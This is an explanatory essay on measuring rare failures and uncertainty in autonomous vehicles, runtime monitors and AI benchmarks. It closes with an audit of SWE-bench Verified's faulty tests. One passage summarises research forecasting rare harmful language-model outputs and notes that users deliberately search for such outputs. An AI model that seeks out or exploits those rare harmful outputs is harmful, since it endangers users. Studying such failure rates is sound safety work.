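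In November 2026, for example, California suspended Waymo's driverless freeway service after a car entered a construction zone and another tried to overtake police officers who were holding back traffic (SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*). Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the company's filing lists eleven incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision or injury, so they would not have affected a crash rate even if the comparison had included freeways. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that aggregate safety dashboards can understate such edge cases.

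Waymo's record is the best available evidence of its average injury rate, and good evidence of the rate on similar streets, in similar weather and with similar software. If any of these changes, the record cannot replace tests of individual conditions.

### Plain simulation and its cost

Simulation can supply the missing miles without endangering anyone. In plain, or *Monte Carlo*, simulation, a computer draws the weather, the traffic and the sensor noise at random, with the frequencies they are assumed to have on the road. It simulates the drive and records whether the car crashes. The estimated failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs, n. Its relative standard error is

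√((1 − p)/(n × p)),

which is approximately one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. If the failure probability is one in a million, 100 failures take about 100 million runs.

In a recent study of a driverless truck, Warner, Eddy and colleagues needed just over 26 hours to simulate 2,000 manoeuvres, or 47 seconds each. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one machine 150 years and cost about $1.6 million at the rental price they give, $1.20 an hour. A large company could spread the work over thousands of machines and pay for this once, but hardly for every manoeuvre and every software update.

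Plain simulation can underestimate the failure rate when there are too few runs. If the probability of failure is one in a million per run, a million runs have a 37% chance of producing no failures, which gives an estimated rate of zero. The zero-failure bound corrects for this, but no statistical bound can correct for a simulator that leaves out a cause of failure, such as dirt on the lens.

### Importance sampling

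*Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and gives each failure a correspondingly smaller weight. Let f(x) be the probability of a set of conditions x on the road and g(x) its probability in the simulation. The estimated failure rate from n runs is

(1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × w(xᵢ), with w(x) = f(x)/g(x),

where I is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose dense fog affects one drive in 10,000, and a car fails on one in 100 of those drives but never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is one in a million. An engineer simulates 20,000 drives and puts half of them in dense fog. Each foggy drive then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 100 of the 10,000 foggy drives fail, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, which is one in a million. The estimate's relative error is 10%, the same as for plain simulation with 100 million runs.

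The saving depends on knowing which conditions cause failures. Suppose the car also fails on half of all drives into low sun on a wet road, and that one drive in 100,000 meets this condition. The true failure rate is now six in a million. The 10,000 simulated drives without fog include an average of only 0.1 drives with low sun on a wet road, so there is a 95% chance that the simulation produces no failures of this kind. The engineer then reports a rate of one in a million with an apparent error of 10%, although the true rate is six times as high. If one such drive does fail, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate a hundredfold.

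Another problem is that weights can become very large in long simulations. If sensor noise changes at every time step, the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all the steps, so a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of nearly 14,000. The correct answer may then depend on a few rare runs with very large weights, and most experiments will miss those runs and underestimate the failure rate. Engineers can limit the weights by drawing some of the runs from the natural frequencies. This makes the estimate more stable, but those runs find an unexpected failure no faster than plain simulation does.

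### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. The engineer chooses a measure of how close a run is to failure, such as the distance between car and pedestrian, and sets levels at, for example, 10, 6, 4, 2, 1 and 0 metres. The method then works as follows:

1. Simulate N runs and note which of them reach the first level.
2. Copy the state of those runs at the moment they reached it, until there are N runs again.
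3. Continue each copy with new random disturbances and note which reach the second level.
4. Repeat this up to the last level, and multiply the proportions that succeeded at each.

If one run in ten reaches each next level, the six proportions multiply to 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In the ideal case, where the results at different levels are independent, their relative variances add up:

6 × (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × N) = 54/N.

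A relative error of 10% means a relative variance of 0.01, so N = 5,400. Six levels require 6 × 5,400 = 32,400 runs, about 3,000 times fewer than plain simulation. Most are also shorter, because they start partway through a drive.

Copies of the same run share a history, so their outcomes are not fully independent. If all the runs that reach the last level descend from two of the original 5,400, the formula greatly understates the error. The method also requires a simulator that can save and restore the complete state of the car's software, which may be difficult with a commercial product.

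The estimate is too low if the chosen measure is a poor guide to danger. Suppose most runs reach the first levels by creeping past a pedestrian in slow traffic, while in a few others the car approaches at 50 km/h without having detected the pedestrian. The fast runs are the most dangerous, but judged by distance alone they can look safe until the last second. If the original runs include none of them, the later levels will contain only slow traffic. A better measure would combine distance with speed, or include whether the detector has found the pedestrian.

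### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for failures by trial and error. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) says the method aims to find the most likely failures, and gives the example of a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions. A learning program, the adversary, chooses a disturbance at each moment of a simulation. It earns reward for causing a failure and loses reward for unlikely disturbances, so it learns to cause failures with the most plausible disturbances it can.

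Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this method on the planning software of a commercial driverless truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the adversary adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The researchers compared the method with plain simulation and with a diffusion model that learns to generate disturbances by training repeatedly on the most dangerous 30% of its earlier ones.

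| Method | Test runs | Collisions | Average log-probability of the disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0 | Not comparable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 9 runs | −1,491 |

The 94.6% is how often an adversary caused collisions after 1,000 training runs, not the truck's failure rate. By the zero-failure bound, the plain simulation supports a failure rate below 3/2,000, or 0.15%, under the assumed noise. The study does not estimate the true rate, which could be one in a thousand or one in a billion.

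To estimate a rate, the researchers would have to weight each failure by f(x)/g(x), as in importance sampling. They would need to know how likely the adversary was to choose each disturbance, and its choices would have to cover all the important kinds of failure, which they did not because it tended to repeat one pattern. The adversary also missed the most likely failures, since those from the diffusion model were far more probable. This order is clear from the log-probabilities, although each is a sum up to the moment of collision and so depends partly on how long the run lasted.

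The results are more useful for finding faults. When the researchers moved the cut-in 5 metres nearer or farther, the trained adversary caused a collision in all 200 runs. Engineers could replay such disturbances after each software update to check whether a known weakness remains. Of the diffusion model's nine collisions, the researchers classed four as physically unavoidable and five as failures of the planning software, which its developers can fix.

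Warner and colleagues assumed the sensor's noise rather than measuring it on a real sensor. Their simulated errors are random, with a typical size that grows from 1 metre at close range to 2 metres at 50 metres along the road. They regard this as an upper limit, so a truck whose sensor stays within it should be at least as safe as the simulated one. But their probability model treats the errors at successive moments as independent. Independent errors of 2 metres average out to about 0.4 metres over 25 readings, whereas a misaligned sensor can be wrong by 2 metres in the same direction every time. A sensor could therefore meet the limit on error size and still be more dangerous than the simulated one.

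### Every rate depends on assumed frequencies

Like the average error rate, a failure rate weights each condition by its frequency, so errors in the frequencies make the estimate wrong. In the importance sampling example, the engineer assumed dense fog on one drive in 10,000. If it actually occurs on one in 5,000, the true failure rate is two in a million, and simulating more drives won't correct the estimate.

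Frequencies of rare conditions are difficult to measure. If the 182 hours of dense fog recorded at Cardington came from 30 separate fogs (an invented number), chance alone would make their frequency uncertain by about 18%, not counting variation between years and places. If the total uncertainty in the frequency is 50% and the simulation adds 10%, the combined uncertainty is √(0.5² + 0.1²), or 51%. Running a hundred times as many simulations would reduce this only to 50%.

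How often failures occur together matters even more. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person once in a million. If 1% of the camera's misses occur in fog that also blinds the lidar, both miss the same person at least once in 100,000. An engineer who simulates the two sensors separately and multiplies their miss rates will report a rate at least ten times too low.

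Engineers should therefore publish the assumed frequencies with the rate and show how far it moves when each one varies within its uncertainty.

### Extrapolating from near misses

*Extreme value theory* estimates the probability of events more extreme than any in the data. It is the standard way to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. For a wide class of random quantities, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold u approximately follow one family of curves, the *generalised Pareto distribution*:

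P(exceeding u by more than y, given that u is exceeded) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ describes the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the tail decays. If ξ is positive, very large values remain relatively likely. If ξ is negative, the quantity has a maximum. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ).

Suppose a car can brake at up to 7 m/s², and engineers record how hard it has to brake in 100,000 encounters with pedestrians. In 1,000 of them, or 1%, it needs more than 3 m/s², exceeding that threshold by 0.5 m/s² on average. With ξ = 0, the probability of needing more than 7 m/s² is 0.01 × exp(−4/0.5), or about 3.4 in a million, and the engineers can calculate this even if the data contain no crashes.

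The result is very sensitive to the shape of the tail. If ξ is 0.1 and σ is unchanged, the probability is 28 in a million, eight times as high. With 1,000 excesses, the standard uncertainty of ξ is about 0.03. When the uncertainty in σ is also included, the 95% interval for the probability runs from about a fifth of the estimate to about five times the estimate. The estimate is still useful, because the zero-failure formula gives only an upper bound of 30 in a million for 100,000 encounters without a crash.

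The extrapolation assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses. If the near misses come from late braking but the worst crashes come from never detecting the pedestrian, the recorded braking contains no information about those crashes. In the truck study, five of the nine collisions that the diffusion model found never required braking above 7 m/s², the truck's maximum, so extrapolating required braking up to that limit would have missed them.

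Combining data from different conditions can also distort the estimate. If nearly all the readings beyond the threshold come from dry days, the fitted curve describes dry days, while the crashes may happen on ice. Several readings from one encounter are not independent, so engineers should keep only the most extreme one. They should also repeat the calculation with several thresholds, because a result that changes greatly with the threshold is unreliable. A software update can change the tail of the distribution, so engineers should collect new near-miss data afterwards.

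### Rare outputs of language models

A developer who tests a language model on 10,000 prompts and sees no harmful answer can claim a rate below 3 in 10,000. At 10 million queries a day, that would still allow up to 3,000 harmful answers daily. Two research groups have tried to estimate the rates of outputs too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated how often small models would produce a particular word on random inputs. Importance sampling worked better than extrapolating from the models' internal activity, and both worked better than plain sampling. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, used extreme value theory. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each query in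 a small sample, then extrapolated from the highest of these probabilities to the highest in a much larger set of queries. Their forecasts held up for sets up to about a thousand times larger than the sample. The method assumes that future queries resemble the sample, which may not hold when users deliberately search for harmful answers.

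## Uncertainty at the edge of the operating domain

Suppose tests show that a car's pedestrian detector reaches its maximum permitted miss rate when rain falls at 20 mm/h, and the car's rain sensor currently reads 12 mm/h. Both numbers could be wrong, so the car may not be well inside its operational design domain (ODD), even though the reading is 8 mm/h below the limit.

### An uncertainty budget

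An *uncertainty budget* is a table of the known sources of uncertainty in a result, with each source's standard uncertainty (its typical error, expressed as a standard deviation). The figures in this budget are invented.

| Source | Basis for the estimate | Standard uncertainty, mm/h | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: calibration of the rain sensor | Certificate gives ±2 at two standard deviations | 1 | 1 |
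| Reading: drift since calibration | Maker gives limits of ±3.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Reading: chance in the number of drops counted | Repeated readings in steady rain | 2 | 4 |
| Boundary: drop sizes, which the rain rate does not reflect | Simulation with recorded drop sizes | 4 | 16 |
| Boundary: differences between cameras of the same model | Tests of a sample of cameras | 2 | 4 |
| Boundary: limited number of test pedestrians | Statistics of the misses | 2 | 4 |
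| Boundary: rain rate on the test track | Certificate of the track's gauge | 1 | 1 |

The third column follows rules from the standard guide, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). If a certificate states an uncertainty at two standard deviations, the engineer divides it by two. If a manufacturer gives only limits, and any error between them seems equally likely, the engineer divides the limit by √3, so ±3.5 becomes about 2.

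If the sources of error are independent, their variances add. The standard uncertainty is then √9 = 3 mm/h for the reading, √25 = 5 mm/h for the boundary, and √34 ≈ 5.8 mm/h for the difference between them. Drop size accounts for almost half of this last variance. Eliminating both calibration errors would reduce the uncertainty of the difference only from 5.8 to 5.7 mm/h.

JCGM (2008) warns against counting a source of uncertainty twice. If the engineers had found the boundary by testing in many natural showers, the scatter of their results would already include the effect of drop size, and a separate row for it would exaggerate the total. The entries are also uncertain. For example, a standard deviation calculated from ten observations has a relative uncertainty of 24% (JCGM, 2008).

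Correlation changes the sum. If r is the correlation between the errors in the reading and in the boundary, the uncertainty of the difference is

√(3² + 5² − 2r × 3 × 5).

If the track's gauge and the car's sensor were calibrated against the same faulty reference, the boundary and the reading are wrong in the same direction, so their errors are positively correlated. At r = 0.5, the uncertainty falls to 4.4 mm/h. A negative correlation is more dangerous. It can arise if the car's sensor misses small drops and these also obscure the camera more than large ones do. In drizzle-like rain, the true rate is then higher than the reading and the true boundary is lower than 20 mm/h. At r = −0.5, the uncertainty rises to 7 mm/h.

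### An uncertain reading and an uncertain boundary

The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory argue that discussions of whether a car has left its operational design domain (ODD) focus on uncertainty in the measured conditions and pay much less attention to uncertainty in the ODD's boundary. They compare the car to a driver on a road with too few speed-limit signs, who would gain more from additional signs than from a better speedometer because not knowing the limit is the larger source of error.

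The usual calculation for checking a measurement against a limit comes from JCGM (2012), in its guide to conformity assessment. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that the true value is below an upper limit is

Φ((limit − reading)/u),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and u is the uncertainty of the reading. JCGM treats the limit as a fixed constant. This is reasonable for a legal limit on mercury in waste water, which is whatever the regulation states. With a fixed limit of 20 mm/h, a reading of 12 and u = 3, the chance of being outside is only 0.4%.

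But engineers had to measure the rain rate at which the detector becomes unreliable, so its uncertainty counts too, and u should be the combined 5.8 mm/h. The chance of being outside the operating domain is then Φ(−8/5.8), or about 8.5%, more than twenty times as high.

| Change | Uncertainty of reading | Uncertainty of boundary | Combined | Chance of being outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 5.8 | 8.5% |
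| Sensor twice as good | 1.5 | 5 | 5.2 | 6.3% |
| Perfect sensor | 0 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.5% |
| Boundary known twice as well | 3 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 2.0% |
| Boundary known exactly | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.4% |

Halving the boundary's uncertainty therefore helps more than a perfect rain sensor would. The engineers could do this by testing more cameras and pedestrians, or by adding drop size to the ODD. Adding drop size works only if the car can get that measurement on the road, perhaps from a roadside instrument. If the boundary were already known to within 1 mm/h, the money would be better spent on the sensor.

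The 8.5% is approximate. If the boundary's uncertainty of 5 came from ten observations, it could easily be 3.8 or 6.2, which would make the chance of being outside 5% or 12%. Being outside means only that the car's detector misses more pedestrians than the specification permits, not that the car will hit someone.

### Margins, better sensors and fallbacks

One response is to stop driving at a reading below the boundary. *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), published by the UK's accreditation body, UKAS, gives worked examples of such rules, in which a laboratory accepts an item only if the probability of false acceptance is no higher than a set maximum. For a maximum of 5%, the reading must be below the boundary by at least 1.645 times the combined uncertainty, or 9.6 mm/h, so the car may drive at readings up to 10.4 mm/h. The 10 mm/h limit on the detector's data sheet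 would therefore be about right for this boundary.

The margin reduces operating time. Suppose the sensor shows rain for 700 hours a year and the readings follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 mm/h. Without a margin, the car would stop for 13 hours a year, but at a reading of 20 mm/h it would have an even chance of being outside its ODD.

| | Highest reading at 5% risk | Hours lost a year | Highest reading at 1% risk | Hours lost a year |
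|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present uncertainties | 10.4 mm/h | 87 | 6.4 mm/h | 193 |
| Sensor twice as good | 11.4 mm/h | 71 | 7.9 mm/h | 145 |
| Boundary known twice as well | 13.6 mm/h | 46 | 10.9 mm/h | 79 |

A company can use such a table to compare the price of a better sensor with the value of the hours it recovers. At 5% risk, a sensor twice as good recovers 16 hours per car each year, and better knowledge of the boundary recovers 41. The better sensor also has to go into every car, whereas one test programme improves knowledge of the boundary for the whole fleet.

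ISO/IEC (2012) notes that acceptance limits can balance the risk of accepting something that fails the requirement against the risk of rejecting something that meets it. For the car, pedestrians bear most of the first risk and the operator bears the second. If the car stops at a reading of 11 mm/h, there is a 94% chance that the stop was unnecessary.

Accounting for the local climate can lower the estimated chance that the system is outside its operating domain. Heavy rain is rarer than moderate rain, so a reading of 12 mm/h comes from a true rate of 10 mm/h more often than from one of 14 mm/h. If true rain rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 mm/h, the estimated chance at that reading falls from 8.5% to 4.6%. A company that uses this correction has to recalculate it for each place, because it is smaller where heavy rain is more common.

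The other response is a *fallback manoeuvre*, such as slowing down or stopping at the roadside. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory point out that a car needs one even with a wide margin, because the weather can still exceed the boundary. A typical rain sensor takes a minute to produce an average, and a car at 50 km/h covers 830 metres in that time, so it can be deep inside a cloudburst before the reading changes.

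Slowing down is often the less disruptive fallback. At 30 km/h, the car from the earlier braking example stops in about 9 metres instead of 21, so it can still stop in time if its detector's range has halved. Stopping is more disruptive and creates a new hazard if the car blocks a lane or a whole fleet stops in the same storm. If readings hover around the limit, the car may also stop and start repeatedly. Designers can prevent this by requiring the reading to fall well below the limit before the car resumes, but this keeps the car stopped for longer.

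### Two ways to notice

A car can begin a fallback only if it detects that it has left its operational design domain (ODD). The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory distinguish *explicit* awareness, where the car measures current conditions and compares them with the ODD, from *implicit* awareness, where it detects that its sensors are compromised.

Explicit awareness gives a reason for each alarm in physical units, and an engineer can check the rule that triggered it. But this approach covers only listed conditions, so a car that measures rain, fog and light will not detect an unlisted hazard such as a plastic bag over the camera.

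A system with implicit awareness can detect the bag without having a label for it. Implicit awareness is harder to get right, because a blinded detector can output no rectangles, just as a working one can on an empty street. *TRIM* (2026) describes a missed pedestrian as a silent failure, because the planning software receives no sign that anything is missing. Tesla's degradation detection is an attempt at implicit awareness.

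### How out-of-distribution detectors work

An *out-of-distribution detector* is a program that flags inputs unlike the training data. It calculates a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Designers have several kinds of score to choose from:

- Image statistics. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, calculate the brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image. They flag an image if any of the four is among the most extreme values in the training data.
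- Distance. The monitor stores the network's internal values for the training images. It then measures how far the values for a new image are from, say, the fifth-nearest stored ones.
- Boxes. The monitor records the ranges of internal values that accompanied correct detections, and flags a detection whose values fall outside all of them.
- Confidence. The monitor rejects predictions with low confidence scores. It cannot help with a pedestrian for whom the network produced no rectangle.

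Dario and colleagues reserve "out-of-distribution" for monitors that examine only the input. They use "out-of-model-scope" for monitors that examine the network's internal values or outputs, because either an unusual image or a mistake by the network could trigger an alarm.

A common way to score a monitor is the *AUROC*, the probability that it gives a higher alarm score to a random bad image than to a random good one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. The result depends on what counts as bad. Many tests count any unusual image as bad, but a detector can work well on unusual images and fail on ordinary ones. For safety, a bad image is one on which the detector makes a mistake.

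Dario and colleagues use three measures that follow this definition. *Safety gain* is the share of all images on which the detector was wrong and the monitor raised an alarm. *Residual hazard* is the share on which the detector was wrong and the monitor raised no alarm. *Availability cost* is the share on which the detector was right and the monitor rejected the image.

### Misses and false alarms in recent tests

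Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images of the view from a landing aircraft. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD, the second used the four image statistics, and the third used boxes. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from the training data. The last column follows from the other figures.

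| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Boxes | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors (9.7 of 20.2 points), but they rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught 8.2 points. The researchers conclude that the monitors complement one another because their individual gains nearly add up, but monitors that rejected images at random would also complement one another. Only the box monitor did clearly better than chance, catching almost twice as many errors as random rejection at the same rate.

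In the ODD monitor result, the network was wrong on 22% of the images outside the permitted approach cone and 20% of those inside it. The boundary barely separated the images the network got wrong from those it got right, even though the aircraft's position and attitude were known exactly.

In a second test, the researchers added fog, blur, noise and brightness to the images. The ODD monitor could not detect any of these because it had no weather data. In the thickest fog, the image statistics caught 96% of the errors but also rejected 94% of the images the network handled correctly. In the thinnest fog, they rejected a smaller share of the errors (37%) than of the correctly handled images (41%). Under a medium "frosted" blur, the image statistics missed 84% of the errors. The box monitor rejected fewer correctly handled images but caught only 27% of the errors in thick fog and 6% in the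 strongest noise.

Dario and colleagues accept frequent false alarms in such conditions because the conditions are rare. That argument would fail on the foggy coast, where they are common. Dario and colleagues also acknowledge that systems with these monitors are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested whether monitors could predict when a detector would miss a person. They used 2,693 ordinary photographs and counted an image as a failure if the detector missed anyone in it. Three out-of-distribution methods had AUROCs of 52.5% to 54.3%, barely better than guessing. This is unsurprising because the detector failed on images similar to its training data.

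The paper's own monitor reached 92.9%. It compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and raises an alarm when the two disagree. Unlike the other three monitors, it learned from images labelled according to whether the detector had missed someone. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. A simpler way of combining the same two networks reached 83.7%, so most of the gain seems to come from the labels and the second network rather than the way of comparing them.

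The improvement was much smaller on images with rain, snow or fog, where the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The number of people missed per accepted person fell by 16% on these images, compared with 57% on ordinary photographs. The paper's conclusion also gives a figure of about 85% for unfamiliar kinds of image, but its results show an average of 34.2% over six kinds, including cartoons and sketches.

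Rejecting an image also does not find the people the detector missed. The photographs contain four people on average, and a detector is more likely to miss someone in a crowded image. The monitor could therefore score well partly by rejecting crowded scenes, which a car in a city cannot avoid. Testing it separately on images with one person would show how much crowding contributes to its score.

A 5% false-alarm rate is high for a car, because at 30 frames per second it means 1.5 false alarms a second. If the car is outside its domain 1% of the time and the monitor catches 90% of those frames, only about 15% of its alarms are genuine. Requiring several alarms in a row removes brief false ones but delays the response. *TRIM* tracks a lidar detector's internal values from frame to frame, because signs of an upcoming missed detection may appear across frames even when no single frame looks abnormal.

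### Passing sensor uncertainty through a network

Monitors give an alarm but not the numerical value that an uncertainty budget requires. An engineer who knows the uncertainty in a sensor's readings would like to calculate the resulting uncertainty in the network's output. JCGM's standard method multiplies the input uncertainty by the slope of the function that converts input into output. Adel and colleagues note that this method requires the function to be nearly straight over the range of likely inputs.

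Neural networks often violate this condition. Many consist of units that output max(0, W), where W is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs, so the slope jumps from 0 to 1 at W = 0. If W is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the correct output uncertainty is 0.58, but the slope method gives either 0 or 1, depending on whether it uses the slope below or above W = 0.

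Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, derive exact formulas for networks with one layer of such units. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, so does each W. For a W with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the unit's average output is

σφ(μ/σ) + μΦ(μ/σ),

where φ is the normal density. A longer formula gives the average product of two units' outputs, which accounts for the correlation between them. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs, so its mean and variance follow directly.

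They checked the formulas on a 12-unit network that estimates the health of lithium-ion batteries from two electrical measurements. For each of 40 test batteries, they also drew random inputs, ran the network on each and calculated the mean and variance of the outputs. The typical difference between this mean and the one from the formulas fell from 0.0022 with a thousand draws to 0.00007 with a million. This is in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws, as it should be if the formulas are exact.

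In a pedestrian detector, the values no longer follow a normal distribution after the first layer. Thompson and McCrory suggest treating them as normal in every layer, which gives only an approximation. The detector also outputs a class, such as "pedestrian". *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) points out that JCGM's guides cover numerical quantities but not classification.

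Random sampling works for a network of any depth. An engineer could make 1,000 copies of an image, add different random noise of the measured size to each, and count how often the detector finds the pedestrian. This takes about half a minute at 30 images per second, which is fast enough for a laboratory but too slow for the road. If the detector finds the pedestrian in 700 copies, the sensor's noise clearly affects detection. If it misses the pedestrian in all 1,000, the output has no spread, even though the detector is wrong every time.

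One reason for such overconfidence, according to Adel and colleagues, is that passing input uncertainty through a fixed network ignores the uncertainty in the network's parameters, which were learned from limited training data. Parameter uncertainty should be largest for inputs unlike any in training, so omitting it is most misleading near and beyond the edge of the domain.

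## Test sets and test harnesses as measuring instruments

Like any other instrument, a test can be imprecise or biased, or it can measure the wrong property. These problems are well documented for language models. Developers compare these models mainly on *benchmarks*, which are published sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A *test harness* is the software that presents each task to the model, provides any tools and collects the answers.

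Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, proposed treating a benchmark as a measuring instrument with a stated precision, reproducibility and resolution. They point out that scientists report a length with the characteristics of the instrument that measured it. AI researchers, however, often compare two systems on a benchmark without checking whether it can detect a difference as small as the one between them.

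### The word-similarity test WS353

One example is WS353, a set of 353 word pairs from 2002 that researchers have cited more than 1,500 times. Between 13 and 16 people rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10. A program rates the same pairs, and its score is usually the rank correlation between its ratings and the human averages.

The raters often disagreed. The standard deviation of a pair's ratings averaged 1.7 points. For "precedent" and "antecedent" it was 3.0, with ratings from 0 to 9.5.

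To test reproducibility, Welty and colleagues repeated the survey with 50 new raters. The new averages had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the old ones, but some pairs' ratings changed greatly. The average for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19, probably because the news had changed since 2002.

To find the resolution of WS353, they showed 13 raters two word pairs at a time and asked which pair was more similar, or whether the two were equally similar. Eighty percent of the raters judged "computer" and "keyboard" to be as similar as "planet" and "sun", although the WS353 averages differ by 0.4. The direct comparisons and the WS353 averages reached 95% agreement only for word pairs whose averages differed by at least 1.8. About 46% of possible comparisons within WS353 involve a smaller difference.

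They then re-examined four published systems:

| System | Score, original raters | Score, first repeat | Score, second repeat | Average correlation with a single rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESA | 0.739 | 0.643 | 0.563 | 0.498 |
| TSA | 0.784 | 0.706 | 0.635 | 0.519 |
| CLEAR | 0.810 | 0.715 | 0.642 | 0.544 |
| CLEAR+TSA | 0.841 | 0.748 | 0.670 | 0.562 |

Each system's correlation with a single rater varied from rater to rater with a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.13. Welty and colleagues tested every pair of systems for a difference and got p-values of 0.19 to 0.72. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the systems are equally good, so none of these is strong evidence of a difference. They conclude that WS353 cannot distinguish the four systems.

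That conclusion is too strong. The official score averages at least 13 raters, so its standard uncertainty is about 1.7/√13, or 0.5 points, instead of 1.7. The reported statistics also match an unpaired test, which ignores that the same people rated the words for all four systems. An eccentric rater lowers all four correlations together, and a paired test would remove this shared variation.

The repeated surveys are better evidence. The order of the systems is the same in all three, and the gap between ESA and CLEAR+TSA hardly changes (0.10, 0.11 and 0.11). The gap between TSA and CLEAR shrinks from 0.026 to 0.009 and then 0.007. So WS353 can probably separate the best of these systems from the worst, but not the middle two. All three surveys used the same words, so we can't tell from them whether the order would hold for other words.

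The scores are much less reproducible than the order. CLEAR+TSA, the best system, scored lower with the last group of raters (0.670) than ESA, the worst, did with the original group (0.739). The order changed with the scoring rule. When Welty and colleagues compared distances between word pairs instead of ranks, CLEAR came first with 0.74 and CLEAR+TSA second with 0.65.

Six years later, Perrier (2025) still found in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that AI evaluation "has little in the way of metrology". Researchers have since measured several of the characteristics that Welty and colleagues asked for, but usually one at a time.

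### Comparing two models

The formula for the uncertainty of the detector's miss rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), also applies to an accuracy score. For a score of 80% on 500 independent questions, it gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% intervals of ±1.8 to ±4.4 points for scores on 500 problems, which is consistent with the formula.

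Suppose model P answers 400 of 500 questions correctly and model Q answers 415, for scores of 80% and 83%. From the two scores alone, the uncertainty of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2/500 + 0.83 × 0.17/500), or 2.5 points. The 3-point lead is only 1.2 times its uncertainty, so it could easily be due to chance.

The answers to individual questions contain more information:

| | Q right | Q wrong |
|---|---|---|
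| P right | 390 | 10 |
| P wrong | 25 | 75 |

Only the 35 questions on which the models differ affect the comparison. The uncertainty of the difference is √(25 + 10 − 15²/500)/500, or 1.2 points, so the same lead is now 2.5 times its uncertainty. Engineers get the same kind of gain when they test a detector on the same pedestrians in clear air and in fog.

If a difference has to be twice its uncertainty to count, this benchmark has a resolution of about 5 points when only the scores are available and about 2.4 points when the individual answers are too. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 12,500 questions with the scores alone and about 2,800 with the individual answers. Developers could therefore make their benchmarks more precise with almost no extra effort by publishing every answer.

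### Faults that more questions cannot cure

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, has faults that no formula for sampling uncertainty would reveal. Each problem comes from a real report of a bug or missing feature in one of 12 public Python projects. The model reads the report and changes the code, and its changes must pass all of the hidden tests.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from problems that engineers had screened. It later audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One problem's tests required a function named `get_annotation`,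 a name that appears nowhere in the problem. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not request, such as fixes for two additional bugs.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected because they were hard for its model. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If those 82 were impossible to pass honestly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the remaining 19.1 points may have been due to the test. With 5,000 problems of the same quality, the sampling uncertainty of a score of 80% would fall from 1.8 to 0.6 points, but the highest honest score would still be 83.6%.

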